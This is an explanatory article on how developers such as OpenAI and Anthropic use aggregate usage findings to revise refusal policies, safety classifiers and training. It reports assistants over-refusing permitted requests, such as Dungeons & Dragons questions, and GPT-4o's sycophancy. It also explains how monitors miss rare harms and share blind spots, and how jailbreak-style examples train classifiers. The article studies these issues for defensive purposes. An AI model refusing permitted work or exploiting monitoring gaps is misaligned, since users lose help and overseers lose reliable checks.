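# Using aggregate deployment findings to revise refusal policies, classifiers and model training

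## How developers measure a deployed assistant and what they can change

Developers keep changing AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude after release, partly because of what they learn from records of their use. People hold millions of conversations with a released assistant, and these are usually called production traffic. The developer logs them and can work out, for example, how often the assistant refuses a harmless question or helps with something it should have declined. An aggregate finding is a count, rate or pattern computed over many conversations and reported without showing any single one. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have both described cases in which such findings led them to rewrite a rule, retrain a model or adjust a filter. OpenAI has also described a case in which it drew the wrong conclusion from such findings.

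What a developer can do about a finding depends on where the behaviour came from, which is not always obvious.

### Where an assistant's behaviour comes from

At the bottom is a base model, a large language model that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out how this works for ChatGPT. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers, which people or existing models have written. Reinforcement learning comes next: the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's rules, and whether users like it. In the simplest form the total score is a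 weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is its weight. If a developer adds a new signal and leaves the other weights alone, every older signal now makes up a smaller part of the total, and an answer that used to come second can come first.

The company's model specification sets out in writing how the model should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is Claude's constitution. The document affects the model only once it is applied, for example through training. The principles that guide Claude's training include an instruction to choose the response "most respectful of everyone's privacy", according to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*

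Developers can also change the system prompt, a text they place before every conversation and that users normally don't see. It changes the assistant's behaviour without retraining, sometimes by a lot. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) put 250 harmless questions to Meta's Llama 2. The model refused 38% of them outright with its original system prompt and 14% without it.

Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that run alongside the assistant and flag requests or answers of a defined harmful kind. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company builds its classifiers by prompting or fine-tuning Claude models. Several can run at once during a conversation, each detecting one kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop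 the answer altogether. Users who show a pattern of violations can also lose their accounts.

A developer can change some of these parts much faster than others. Changing the system prompt takes hours. When an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. Restoring the previous model took about 24 hours from the Monday, even though it needed no new training. New post-training is slower still, and OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. A classifier probably falls in between, since the developer can reword its instructions or retrain it without changing the assistant. A developer can edit a specification in an afternoon, but users won't notice any difference until the next round of training or until the developer adds a line to the system prompt.

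Developers often change the system prompt first and retrain the model later. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 (the report published with a new model) notes that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed the problem by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its website, and planned to address it when training later models. But a system prompt only affects the products that use it. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than with no system prompt through the API, the interface for other companies' software.

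A refusal by the model and a refusal by a filter can look alike from the outside. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models from several companies the same biology research prompts and found refusal rates that differed by as much as 94.5 percentage points. The paper attributes most of that spread to how one provider, Anthropic, serves its models rather than to the models' weights, because nearly all the strict refusals came back with the same safety-policy code. This is a reasonable inference, but it was made from outside the company. A developer can check whether the model or a filter produced a refusal, and should do so because it may otherwise spend months retraining a model to fix a problem in a filter.

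### The loop from finding to revision

In a hypothetical case, a developer randomly samples 200,000 conversations from last week's traffic. That is too many for a team to read, so a grader (a language model with written instructions for labelling answers) marks every conversation in which the assistant declined something the developer's policy allows. It marks 600, or 0.3%. Someone sorts these by topic and finds that 150 come from people asking about drug doses for their pets.

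After finding a pattern, the developer must choose what to change. A classifier may be flagging the names of sedatives, post-training may have rewarded the model for declining any question about doses, or the policy may be too vague to train the model well. The developer makes a change, tests the new version, releases it and draws a fresh sample to see whether the 0.3% figure has changed.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process: define the problem, begin to measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, change the model or the product, and measure again. Definition comes before measurement because a grader can only count what its instructions describe. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe good and bad answers in a given kind of conversation. Rating answers still takes judgement.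 When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate answers to users in distress, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, and a grader that copies expert judgement can hardly be more accurate than the experts.

As of 2025, OpenAI tested new models before release by running offline evaluations (fixed sets of prompts, with no live users), having its own experts chat with the model, running separate safety tests, and finally giving the model to a small number of users in an A/B test. An A/B test compares people who get the new version with people who don't, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. It provides good evidence of what users do and like, but not of whether the answers were accurate or good for them.

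The last step is to measure again, but the results can be hard to compare because users and their topics shift between samples, and the developer has often improved its grader in the meantime. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones for this reason. In the pet example, a fall from 0.3% to 0.1% would mean little if someone had rewritten the grader's instructions between the two measurements. If the developer has kept the old sample, running the new grader on it would show whether the new instructions caused the fall.

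### Three uses of the same logs

People who talk about companies "learning from user data" can mean any of three things, and the difference matters for what can go wrong.

A developer can count. It measures how often something happens, and a person looks at the figure and decides what to fix. The conversations themselves need never enter the model. Anthropic's Clio, which sorts conversations into topics, works this way in research, where employees get no access to the raw chats, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*

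A developer can also use the conversations themselves to test or train a model. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a test that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer and has an unreleased model write a new one. If the conversations are added to the training set, they shape the model directly, without anyone first having to find a pattern in them.

A developer can also turn users' reactions into a reward signal, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the April 2025 update. Training then pushes the model towards whatever earned approval. In an A/B test, a person reads the tally of thumbs-up clicks and has a chance to question it before changing the model, but clicks used as a reward shape the model during training without that check.

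Current terms give OpenAI and Anthropic considerable freedom to use consumer chats. OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out, and even then it may train on the whole of any conversation the user rates, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic may train on the chats of users who leave a setting switched on. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records that this setting moved from opt-in to opt-out in autumn 2025. Anthropic may also use chats flagged for safety review to train its safeguards team's models, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026).

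### Over-refusal and under-refusal

A policy, or a classifier that enforces one, can fail in two ways. Over-refusal means declining or blocking a request that the developer's policy allows, and under-refusal means answering a request that the policy says to decline. The corresponding classifier errors are false positives, which are harmless items it flags, and false negatives, which are harmful items it misses. A false positive becomes an over-refusal only if the system blocks something because of it, which doesn't happen when the classifier is used only to count flagged items.

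Outsiders can't apply a developer's internal rules case by case, so they tend to use a looser standard. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as a model's failure to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. A developer with a strict policy and a researcher using this definition could disagree about whether the same refusal was a mistake.

Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reported 0.84 with newer models and a newer test, so the pattern has persisted across several generations of models. It also appears within single product lines. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in cyber-related tests of its coding tool Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests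 much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

A refusal rate on its own is not very informative, because a model that refused everything would also refuse every harmful prompt. *RefusalBench* uses Youden's J, the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. J is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that refuses everything or refuses at random. The version of Claude Opus that refused most had the lowest J of the three in the study.

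### Why a test-set rate is not a traffic rate

Most published over-refusal figures come from test sets of questions chosen because they were likely to provoke over-refusal, so they don't measure how often it happens in real traffic. Researchers had to seek out such questions because, as Cui and colleagues point out, random samples of ordinary prompts yield very few refusals.

Röttger and colleagues wrote the XSTest questions by hand. The set has ten types of safe question, 25 of each, which share vocabulary with dangerous ones (how to kill a Python process, where to buy a can of coke), plus 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Llama 2's 38% is therefore a refusal rate on safe questions designed to look unsafe. The researchers also gave each type equal weight in that average, however often real users ask such questions. GPT-4's 6.4% is 16 refusals, 13 of them on questions about private details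 of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Without that type, the rate is 3 in 225, or 1.3%.

OR-Bench automated the search for safe prompts that models refuse. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts, then rewrote them into harmless ones that still looked suspicious. A panel of three other models removed any that still seemed harmful, which left 80,000 prompts. For a harder subset of about 1,000, Cui and colleagues kept safe prompts that at least three leading models had refused, so a high refusal rate on that subset results from how the prompts were chosen.

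Such test sets also become less useful over time. By 2024, Llama 3 could properly answer nearly all of XSTest's safe questions. *SSP-Bench* found a weak negative correlation (−0.16) between models' XSTest scores and their scores on its own over-refusal test, so a model that does better on an old set won't necessarily do better on a new one.

A measured refusal rate depends on the test questions as well as the model. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts, while Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had an over-refusal rate of 0.08% on the company's own benign requests. Better training explains some of that gap and easier questions explain some, but the two figures don't show how much each contributed or how often Claude refused requests from users.

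Developers' own tests have the same property. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, says that tests across the industry generally use prompts selected to be difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but improvement on them can differ from improvement in production. After an October 2025 update to GPT-5, the share of acceptable answers on a new test set of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania rose from 27% to 93%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so the share of bad answers fell by about 90%. In production traffic, OpenAI estimated that answers falling short in challenging mental-health conversations had become 65% less common. The addendum says that the test's error rates don't represent average traffic, because OpenAI built the set around cases that its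 existing models handled badly. This selection also favours the new model in the comparison, because the set includes the old model's known failures but not any new failures of its replacement.

### What happens when harm is rare

Even with a good classifier and real traffic, the numbers can mislead. Take 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. (All the numbers are invented.)

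| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 5,095 | about 994,905 | 1,000,000 |

Of some 5,095 flags, 95 are right. That is 1.9%.

The classifier is accurate. Its Youden's J is 0.95 − 0.005 = 0.945, close to perfect, and on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, more than 99% of its flags would be correct. But in deployment, harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so wrongly flagging half a percent of them produces about 50 false flags for every harmful conversation. OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

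If the system blocks whatever the classifier flags, it blocks about 53 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Catching more of the harmful conversations barely improves this ratio. Even if the classifier caught all 100, only 2% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would help much more, but it would still leave 500 false alarms, and only 16% of flags would be correct.

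Counting suffers as well. Anyone who took the flags at face value would conclude that 0.51% of conversations are harmful, about fifty times the truth. There is a correction for this. Write p for the true share of harmful conversations, s for the share of them that the classifier catches, e for its false-positive rate and f for the share of all conversations that it flags. Then f = ps + (1 − p)e, and rearranging gives

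p = (f − e) / (s − e).

With the right values, this formula returns the true rate of 0.01%. But if the developer believes the false-positive rate is 0.49% when it is really 0.50%, the formula gives 0.02%, double the true rate. If the developer believes it is 0.51%, the estimate falls below zero. An error of 0.01 percentage points, which no ordinary test would reveal, is as large as the rate the developer wants to measure. This sort of arithmetic is behind OpenAI's caution that small differences in how it measures rare conversations can significantly affect the numbers it reports.

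### Why misses are harder to count than false alarms

Developers can estimate how many flags are false alarms by checking a sample. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 5,095 flagged items would find about 19 that were harmful, and would have a decent estimate within a week. Complaints also help identify false alarms, since users who are wrongly blocked often complain.

The five misses are somewhere among 994,905 conversations that the classifier passed. Nobody who got the harmful help they wanted will write in about it, so the developer has to go and look. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of n unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful. That doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. It only rules out rates so high that a clean sample would have been very unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out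 any p for which this chance is below 5%, so the limit lies where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n.

If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones, the upper bound on the rate of harm among unflagged conversations is 0.03%, which would allow for nearly 300 misses in total. With 95 catches and 300 misses, the classifier would be finding only about 24% of the harmful conversations, and the reviewers' sample could not distinguish it from one that catches 95%. To lower the bound to the true rate of about 5 in a million, they would need to read roughly 600,000 conversations without finding any harm, but a sample of that size would contain three harmful conversations on average.

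A grader can do the reading instead, but the base-rate problem returns in a worse form. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the grader would raise about 1,000 false alarms while looking for five misses. If the developer built the grader and the classifier from the same model family, both may well overlook the same things.

In practice, developers search where misses are more likely. Anthropic looks for unusual spikes in account activity, compares its data with outside reports of threats, watches forums where bad actors might gather, and summarizes the interactions on an account, which can show misuse that no single conversation would reveal. It also pays outsiders, through a bug bounty, to find holes in its defences. These methods find real misses, but developers can't use them to estimate how often misses occur, because the conversations found this way are far from a random sample.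 So when a developer loosens a classifier, the drop in false alarms will appear in the next week's figures, but a rise in misses may not.

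## Clio and the errors of Anthropic's misuse classifiers, 2024

In December 2024, Anthropic described how it had used Clio, its tool for sorting conversations, to check its safety classifiers against real traffic. Claude first writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and uses these lists to group the conversations. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group, along with some from neighbouring groups, and writes a title and description for the group. It also arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at about $49.

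### Comparing concern scores with flag rates

Anthropic already had classifiers that flagged conversations likely to break its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. To check them, Tamkin and colleagues randomly sampled 500,000 conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, dated 31 October to 13 November 2024, and asked a Claude model to rate how concerning each one was from a safety perspective, on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompt gives an example for each score, such as a friendly chat about favourite books for 1, a heated but civil debate about politics for 2, and an explicit threat of violence for 5.

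Each group of conversations then has a mean concern score and a flag rate, the share of its conversations that the existing classifiers flagged. Analysts inspect the groups where one figure is high and the other is low. A table with four invented groups illustrates the comparison.

| Group | Mean concern score | Flag rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a vegetable garden | 1.0 | 0.1% | Harmless, and rightly passed |
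| Explain attacks and sacrifices in chess | 1.1 | 30% | Classifier over-triggers (false positives) |
| Write texts posing as a relative who needs money | 4.2 | 5% | Classifier under-triggers (false negatives) |
| Write emails that imitate a bank | 4.5 | 85% | Harmful, and mostly flagged |

The chess conversations score near the harmless end of the scale, yet the classifiers flag nearly a third of them, perhaps because of the words "attack" and "sacrifice". In a group of 1,000 conversations, that would be about 300 false alarms, probably with a single cause, so one fix might remove most of them. Someone reading flagged conversations in random order would find the same 300 scattered among thousands of others and might never notice what they had in common.

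An analyst can also find false positives more quickly by running Clio only on flagged conversations and looking for groups with low concern scores.

Across the groups in the real sample, the mean concern score and the flag rate had a correlation of 0.71, so each measure accounts for roughly half the variation in the other (0.71 squared is about 0.5). The two measures broadly agree, but much of the variation still needs investigating. The correlation doesn't show how often they agree on individual conversations, because averaging over a group hides errors. For example, if a tenth of a group's conversations are harmful and the classifier flags a different tenth, the flag rate will still equal the share of harmful conversations.

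### The errors Anthropic found

The classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé or a job application. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the personal details in these documents triggered the classifiers, since such details also appear in attempts to track or target someone, which the Usage Policy bans. Programming questions related to security or networking caused false alarms too. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a blog post that summarizes the paper, adds questions about web scraping and explains that the classifiers sometimes mistook such questions for hacking attempts. The classifiers also over-triggered on conversations about choosing profile pictures and about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

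The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, although these also break the policy. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

That 31% doesn't imply a miss rate of 69%, because "sensitive themes" is a vague description and some of the role-play may have been within the rules. Even after a real miss, the user may not have received the forbidden content, because Claude may have refused, and Anthropic had other classifiers that this analysis left out.

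All the misses the paper names involve sexual content or fiction, and none involves weapons, fraud or hacking. The classifiers may have been better in those areas, or such conversations may have been too rare to form groups. Anthropic may also have preferred not to publish weaknesses that someone could exploit.

### What Anthropic changed

Tamkin and colleagues write that understanding these errors can help to improve the classifiers, but they don't report a particular change. The blog post says Anthropic used Clio to highlight the wrong decisions, which helped its systems to flag only real violations. The only specific claim comes from the technology newsletter Platformer, which interviewed the team. It reported in *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* that the Clio team passed the Dungeons & Dragons problem to the trust and safety team, "which refined its classifiers".

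Platformer describes that problem as Claude repeatedly refusing to answer questions about the game, while the paper describes it as classifiers wrongly flagging the conversations. If Claude itself was refusing, refining a classifier would not have helped the players.

Willison (2024), in *Clio*, quotes a video interview in which a member of Anthropic's team describes a separate remedy for Claude's own refusals. The team can look for groups with high refusal or flag rates, decide that a topic is clearly fine, and add examples on that topic to the training data. Anthropic hires people to write new examples and generates others with a model, rather than using the users' own conversations. This is good for privacy, but the new examples may lack whatever caused the refusals. If the hired writers produce tidy questions about paladins while real players paste in pages of damage tables, Claude may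 go on refusing the players.

None of these accounts includes the flag rate for Dungeons & Dragons conversations before and after the change, or any evidence on whether the refined classifiers began to miss real threats. Anthropic could easily have checked the flag rate by running the same concern prompt on a fresh sample and comparing the same groups. There was probably little time to do this before publication, since the sample ended on 13 November and the paper came out on 12 December.

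Later descriptions are just as general. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that research based on Clio, such as work on the emotional effects of using Claude, can inform its safeguards. It added that when its tests or detection systems find harmful answers, it may update the reward models used in training or change the system prompt. Anthropic gave a more specific example in 2026, when it used the same kind of tool to study how people ask Claude for guidance and then retrained Claude on relationship advice.

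Anthropic's public enforcement figures don't establish how accurate its classifiers are. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but the great majority of bans were never appealed. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as using Claude from an unsupported region.

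### Coordinated abuse, launches and elections

The paper describes two other safety uses of Clio, which mostly led to action against accounts. Some abuse can't be detected from a single conversation. In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that had all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but staff investigated and found a network of automated accounts producing spam, which they removed. Accounts in another group used an identical, elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Staff also traced a large amount of suspicious traffic to accounts reselling access to Claude.

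Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy rules for safety work. In research, Clio discards groups with few users, and Willison reports a goal of at least 1,000 users per group. Safety work has no minimum group size, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to accounts and read the conversations.

Anthropic also runs Clio when it expects problems but can't predict what they will be. In October 2024 it released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a desktop computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that involved the feature. Tamkin and colleagues report that the trust and safety team used the results to refine its safety measures, but they don't say which ones.

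Before the November 2024 US election, a Claude model picked out conversations even loosely related to politics or voting, and Clio sorted them into groups. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that in about two-thirds of the election-related conversations during the week of the vote, users asked for explanations of political systems, events and issues or for analysis of political data. Staff looked more closely at the suspicious groups. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which the Usage Policy prohibits. Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the year, including warnings, but doesn't say how many of them began with Clio.

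One election finding led Anthropic to change Claude's instructions, apparently without using Clio. When France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, Claude's training data was too old to include the new dates. Anthropic changed the system prompt and a banner on the website to make the limits of Claude's knowledge clearer.

### When the scorer and the classifier share a blind spot

Tamkin and colleagues treat the concern score as correct when they judge the classifiers. But Claude produces the score and may also produce the flags, since Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models. If the scorer and the classifier both miss some kind of harm, a group of conversations involving it gets a low concern score and a low flag rate, and can't be told apart from a harmless group, such as the one about vegetable gardening.

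Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the scorer and the classifier each miss 20% of them. If their errors are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. The classifier misses 200 conversations, and the scorer catches 160 of those. If the errors have a correlation of ρ and each misses a share m, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

With ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%, and the scorer catches only 80 of the classifier's 200 misses. With ρ = 1, the scorer catches none of them, and the two appear to agree perfectly.

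Anthropic hasn't given a value of ρ for its own systems, but studies of language models as judges suggest that it is above zero. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, so the ten supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If ρ were 0.21, the scorer in the example would catch about 126 of the 200 misses.

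Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a worse result with nine leading models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and the nine together were worth about two independent votes. The best single model did as well as the whole panel or better.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows one way this happens. A judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer, and the effect is especially strong for models from the judge's own provider. Newer models may not solve the problem, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

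None of this work tested misuse classifiers, so the numbers may not apply to Clio. The scorer and the classifiers also do somewhat different jobs, and the missed translations show that they don't make all the same mistakes. The usual remedy of checking the scorer against human labels still applies. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

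In a check of this kind, Anthropic's reviewers rated 200 conversations for harmfulness, and the rank correlation between their ratings and Claude's was 0.84. That is high, but the sample was poorly suited to finding harm that both Claude and the classifiers miss. The classifiers had already flagged half of the conversations, and the other 100 came at random from ordinary traffic, where harm that the classifiers had missed would be rare. The sample may have contained no harmful conversations that both had missed.

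A rank correlation also doesn't show whether Claude is too lenient overall. If Claude had rated every conversation above 1 a point lower than the reviewers did, the correlation would still have been very high. Tamkin and colleagues chose this measure because they use the scores only to compare conversations. It is a reasonable measure if the scores are used to decide which groups to inspect first, but less so if they are treated as the truth. It is also unclear which model produced the scores, since the main text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the appendix names Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model.

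### Deciding which one is right

Even when the score and the flag rate differ, someone still has to work out which is wrong. The concern prompt calls for a rating of how concerning a conversation is, without mentioning the Usage Policy, and a conversation can be very concerning without breaking any rule. The prompt's example of a 4 is a conversation about potential self-harm. A person who tells Claude about suicidal thoughts hasn't violated anything, so a misuse classifier should not flag the conversation, but a group of such conversations would look like classifier misses.

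The opposite can also happen. A polite fundraising email for a political candidate would probably score 1 or 2, even though campaigning is against the policy. A classifier that correctly flagged these emails would therefore appear to be over-triggering, and a developer who trusted the score would loosen it.

Anthropic treats Clio's results as leads. Tamkin and colleagues call them preliminary and say they need further validation before being used in decisions. As of December 2024, Anthropic took no automated action against accounts based on a Clio group alone, and authorized staff could read conversations to check what was happening. These are sensible protections against mistaken bans. The paper doesn't explain what validation a change to a classifier would need, though a bad change could affect far more people than one wrongful ban.

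### Harms too rare to form a group

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding, for example, a single case of extreme misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 is a request for help building a bomb, a sample of 500,000 will contain about five of them. The sorting method puts every conversation into some group, so these five may be grouped with conversations about chemistry homework. In a group of 100, the average size used in the paper's cost estimates, five conversations with a score of 5 and 95 with a score of 1 have a mean of 1.2, which would give an analyst no reason to open the group.

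A developer could avoid this problem by running Clio only on conversations that score 4 or 5, or by having someone read the highest-scoring ones individually. Both methods depend on the scorer recognizing the harm.

Clio also seems to sort harmful material less reliably than ordinary material. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, it put 94% of the ordinary ones in the right broad category but only 84% of the concerning ones. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the gap to Claude's evasiveness about concerning subjects, and part to lower-quality test conversations and overlapping categories.

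People trying to avoid detection could also exploit the grouping. Anthropic keeps the number of groups secret because an attacker could use it to estimate how much coordinated activity would be too little to form its own group.

For computer use, Anthropic added a tool that examines one user at a time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described it in February 2025. Claude summarizes each interaction, combines a user's summaries into a report, and assigns a level of harm that helps staff decide what to read first. Unlike Clio, the tool can pick out a single user who resembles no one else. Staff compared a selection of the interaction summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether harm had occurred.

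The instructions list known harms but also tell Claude to flag anything else overtly harmful. As a result, Claude flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which weren't on the list. Sumers and colleagues write that such findings help Anthropic decide where it needs new classifiers. They also write that the company was extending the method to advanced cyber capabilities and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

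## Anthropic's classifiers for weapons and hacking requests, 2025–2026

Anthropic's 2024 work with Clio described the errors of its misuse classifiers but gave little detail on how the company corrected them. Anthropic has been more open about another family of classifiers, which block help with weapons and, more recently, with hacking. Since early 2025 it has retrained these several times, mostly to block fewer harmless requests and once to block more, and it has usually published a figure. These figures don't form a single series, because they count different things in different systems.

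### From a written list to a classifier

Each of these classifiers starts from a plain-English list of what users may and may not ask for. Anthropic calls the list a constitution, though it is separate from Claude's constitution, the model specification. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) includes the constitution written for chemical weapons. The forbidden requests cover acquiring, producing and weaponizing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The list of allowed requests is much longer and includes the chemistry of baking, common medicines and school laboratory work. It also includes some clearly harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier is meant to block only chemical weapons requests.

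A language model then turns the list into training data. Sharma and colleagues used a model trained to answer any request, however harmful, to write questions and then answers for every category on both sides of the list. A second model removed accidental refusals. Software created more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Every example comes from a known category, so nobody has to label it by hand. The researchers added harmless questions collected from contractors and used no production traffic for this purpose.

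Finally, they fine-tuned Claude models on the labelled examples. One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads Claude's answer as it appears and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If p₁ is the estimate after the first token, p₂ the estimate after the second and so on, the system stops an answer of T tokens whenever

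max(p₁, p₂, …, p_T) > θ,

where θ is a threshold that the developer chooses. One high estimate anywhere is enough, so a long answer has more chances of setting off a false alarm than a short one.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts within limits they had set on false alarms. On longer exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could raise the false-alarm rate by at most half a percentage point.

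This procedure explains why adding the examples generated from the allowed side of the list made the classifiers over 40% better at stopping attacks. A classifier that confuses baking with weapons raises many false alarms, so the developer has to set a high threshold to stay within the limits, and the classifier then misses real attacks. Describing harmless requests better can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

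It also lets the developer act on an aggregate finding. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues looked for harmless topics that one version of the classifier tended to block, added them to the allowed list, generated new examples and retrained, and false positives fell. Anthropic did much the same for Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026.

### From 44% to 0.38 points

The first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But because the team had prioritized robustness, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for it to be released.

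With the same constitution, better training cut the rate from 44% to about 1.74%. The version widely reported in February 2025 raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, but its constitution was limited to chemical weapons, so that figure doesn't show the effect of better training alone. Part of the further drop probably came from giving the classifiers fewer topics to confuse.

Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals, or 19 extra refusals, on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the paper, describes the increase as not statistically significant, so there may have been no real increase.

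That reading is too generous. The paper's error bars treat the refusal rates with and without classifiers as separate proportions, each with its own sampling error, but adding a classifier can't make Claude refuse less. If the researchers ran the classifiers on the same conversations and answers, as they did in a related test, the classifiers added all 19 refusals. The only uncertainty would then be how well 19 in 5,000 represents the rest of the traffic. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.23% to 0.59%, which would mean about 2,300 to 5,900 additional refusals a day on a service with a million daily conversations.

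Nineteen conversations are also too few to show which topics the classifiers were blocking.

### A cheap check and a costly one

The February 2025 system added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. In January 2026, Anthropic described a much cheaper replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A very cheap check screens traffic first, so the expensive classifier reads only a small part of it.

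The low-compute check is a linear probe. It uses Claude's activations, the long list of numbers Claude computes at every token as it reads and writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because Claude has already computed the activations, the probe needs almost no extra compute. In training, the researchers averaged its score over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not trigger it.

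If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the exchange. This one is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, and it sees the question and the answer together. The system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The scores are on a scale where 0 means an even chance of harm. Suppose the probe gives a student's question about nerve agents a score of +2, or 88%, and the second classifier gives it −4, or about 2%. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or about 33%, and the question gets through if the cut-off is 50%. (The scores and the cut-off are invented.)

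Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They used a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic but its verdicts don't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of it, so the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. One weakness of the design is that the second classifier never checks queries the probe doesn't send it, so the probe's threshold has to be low.

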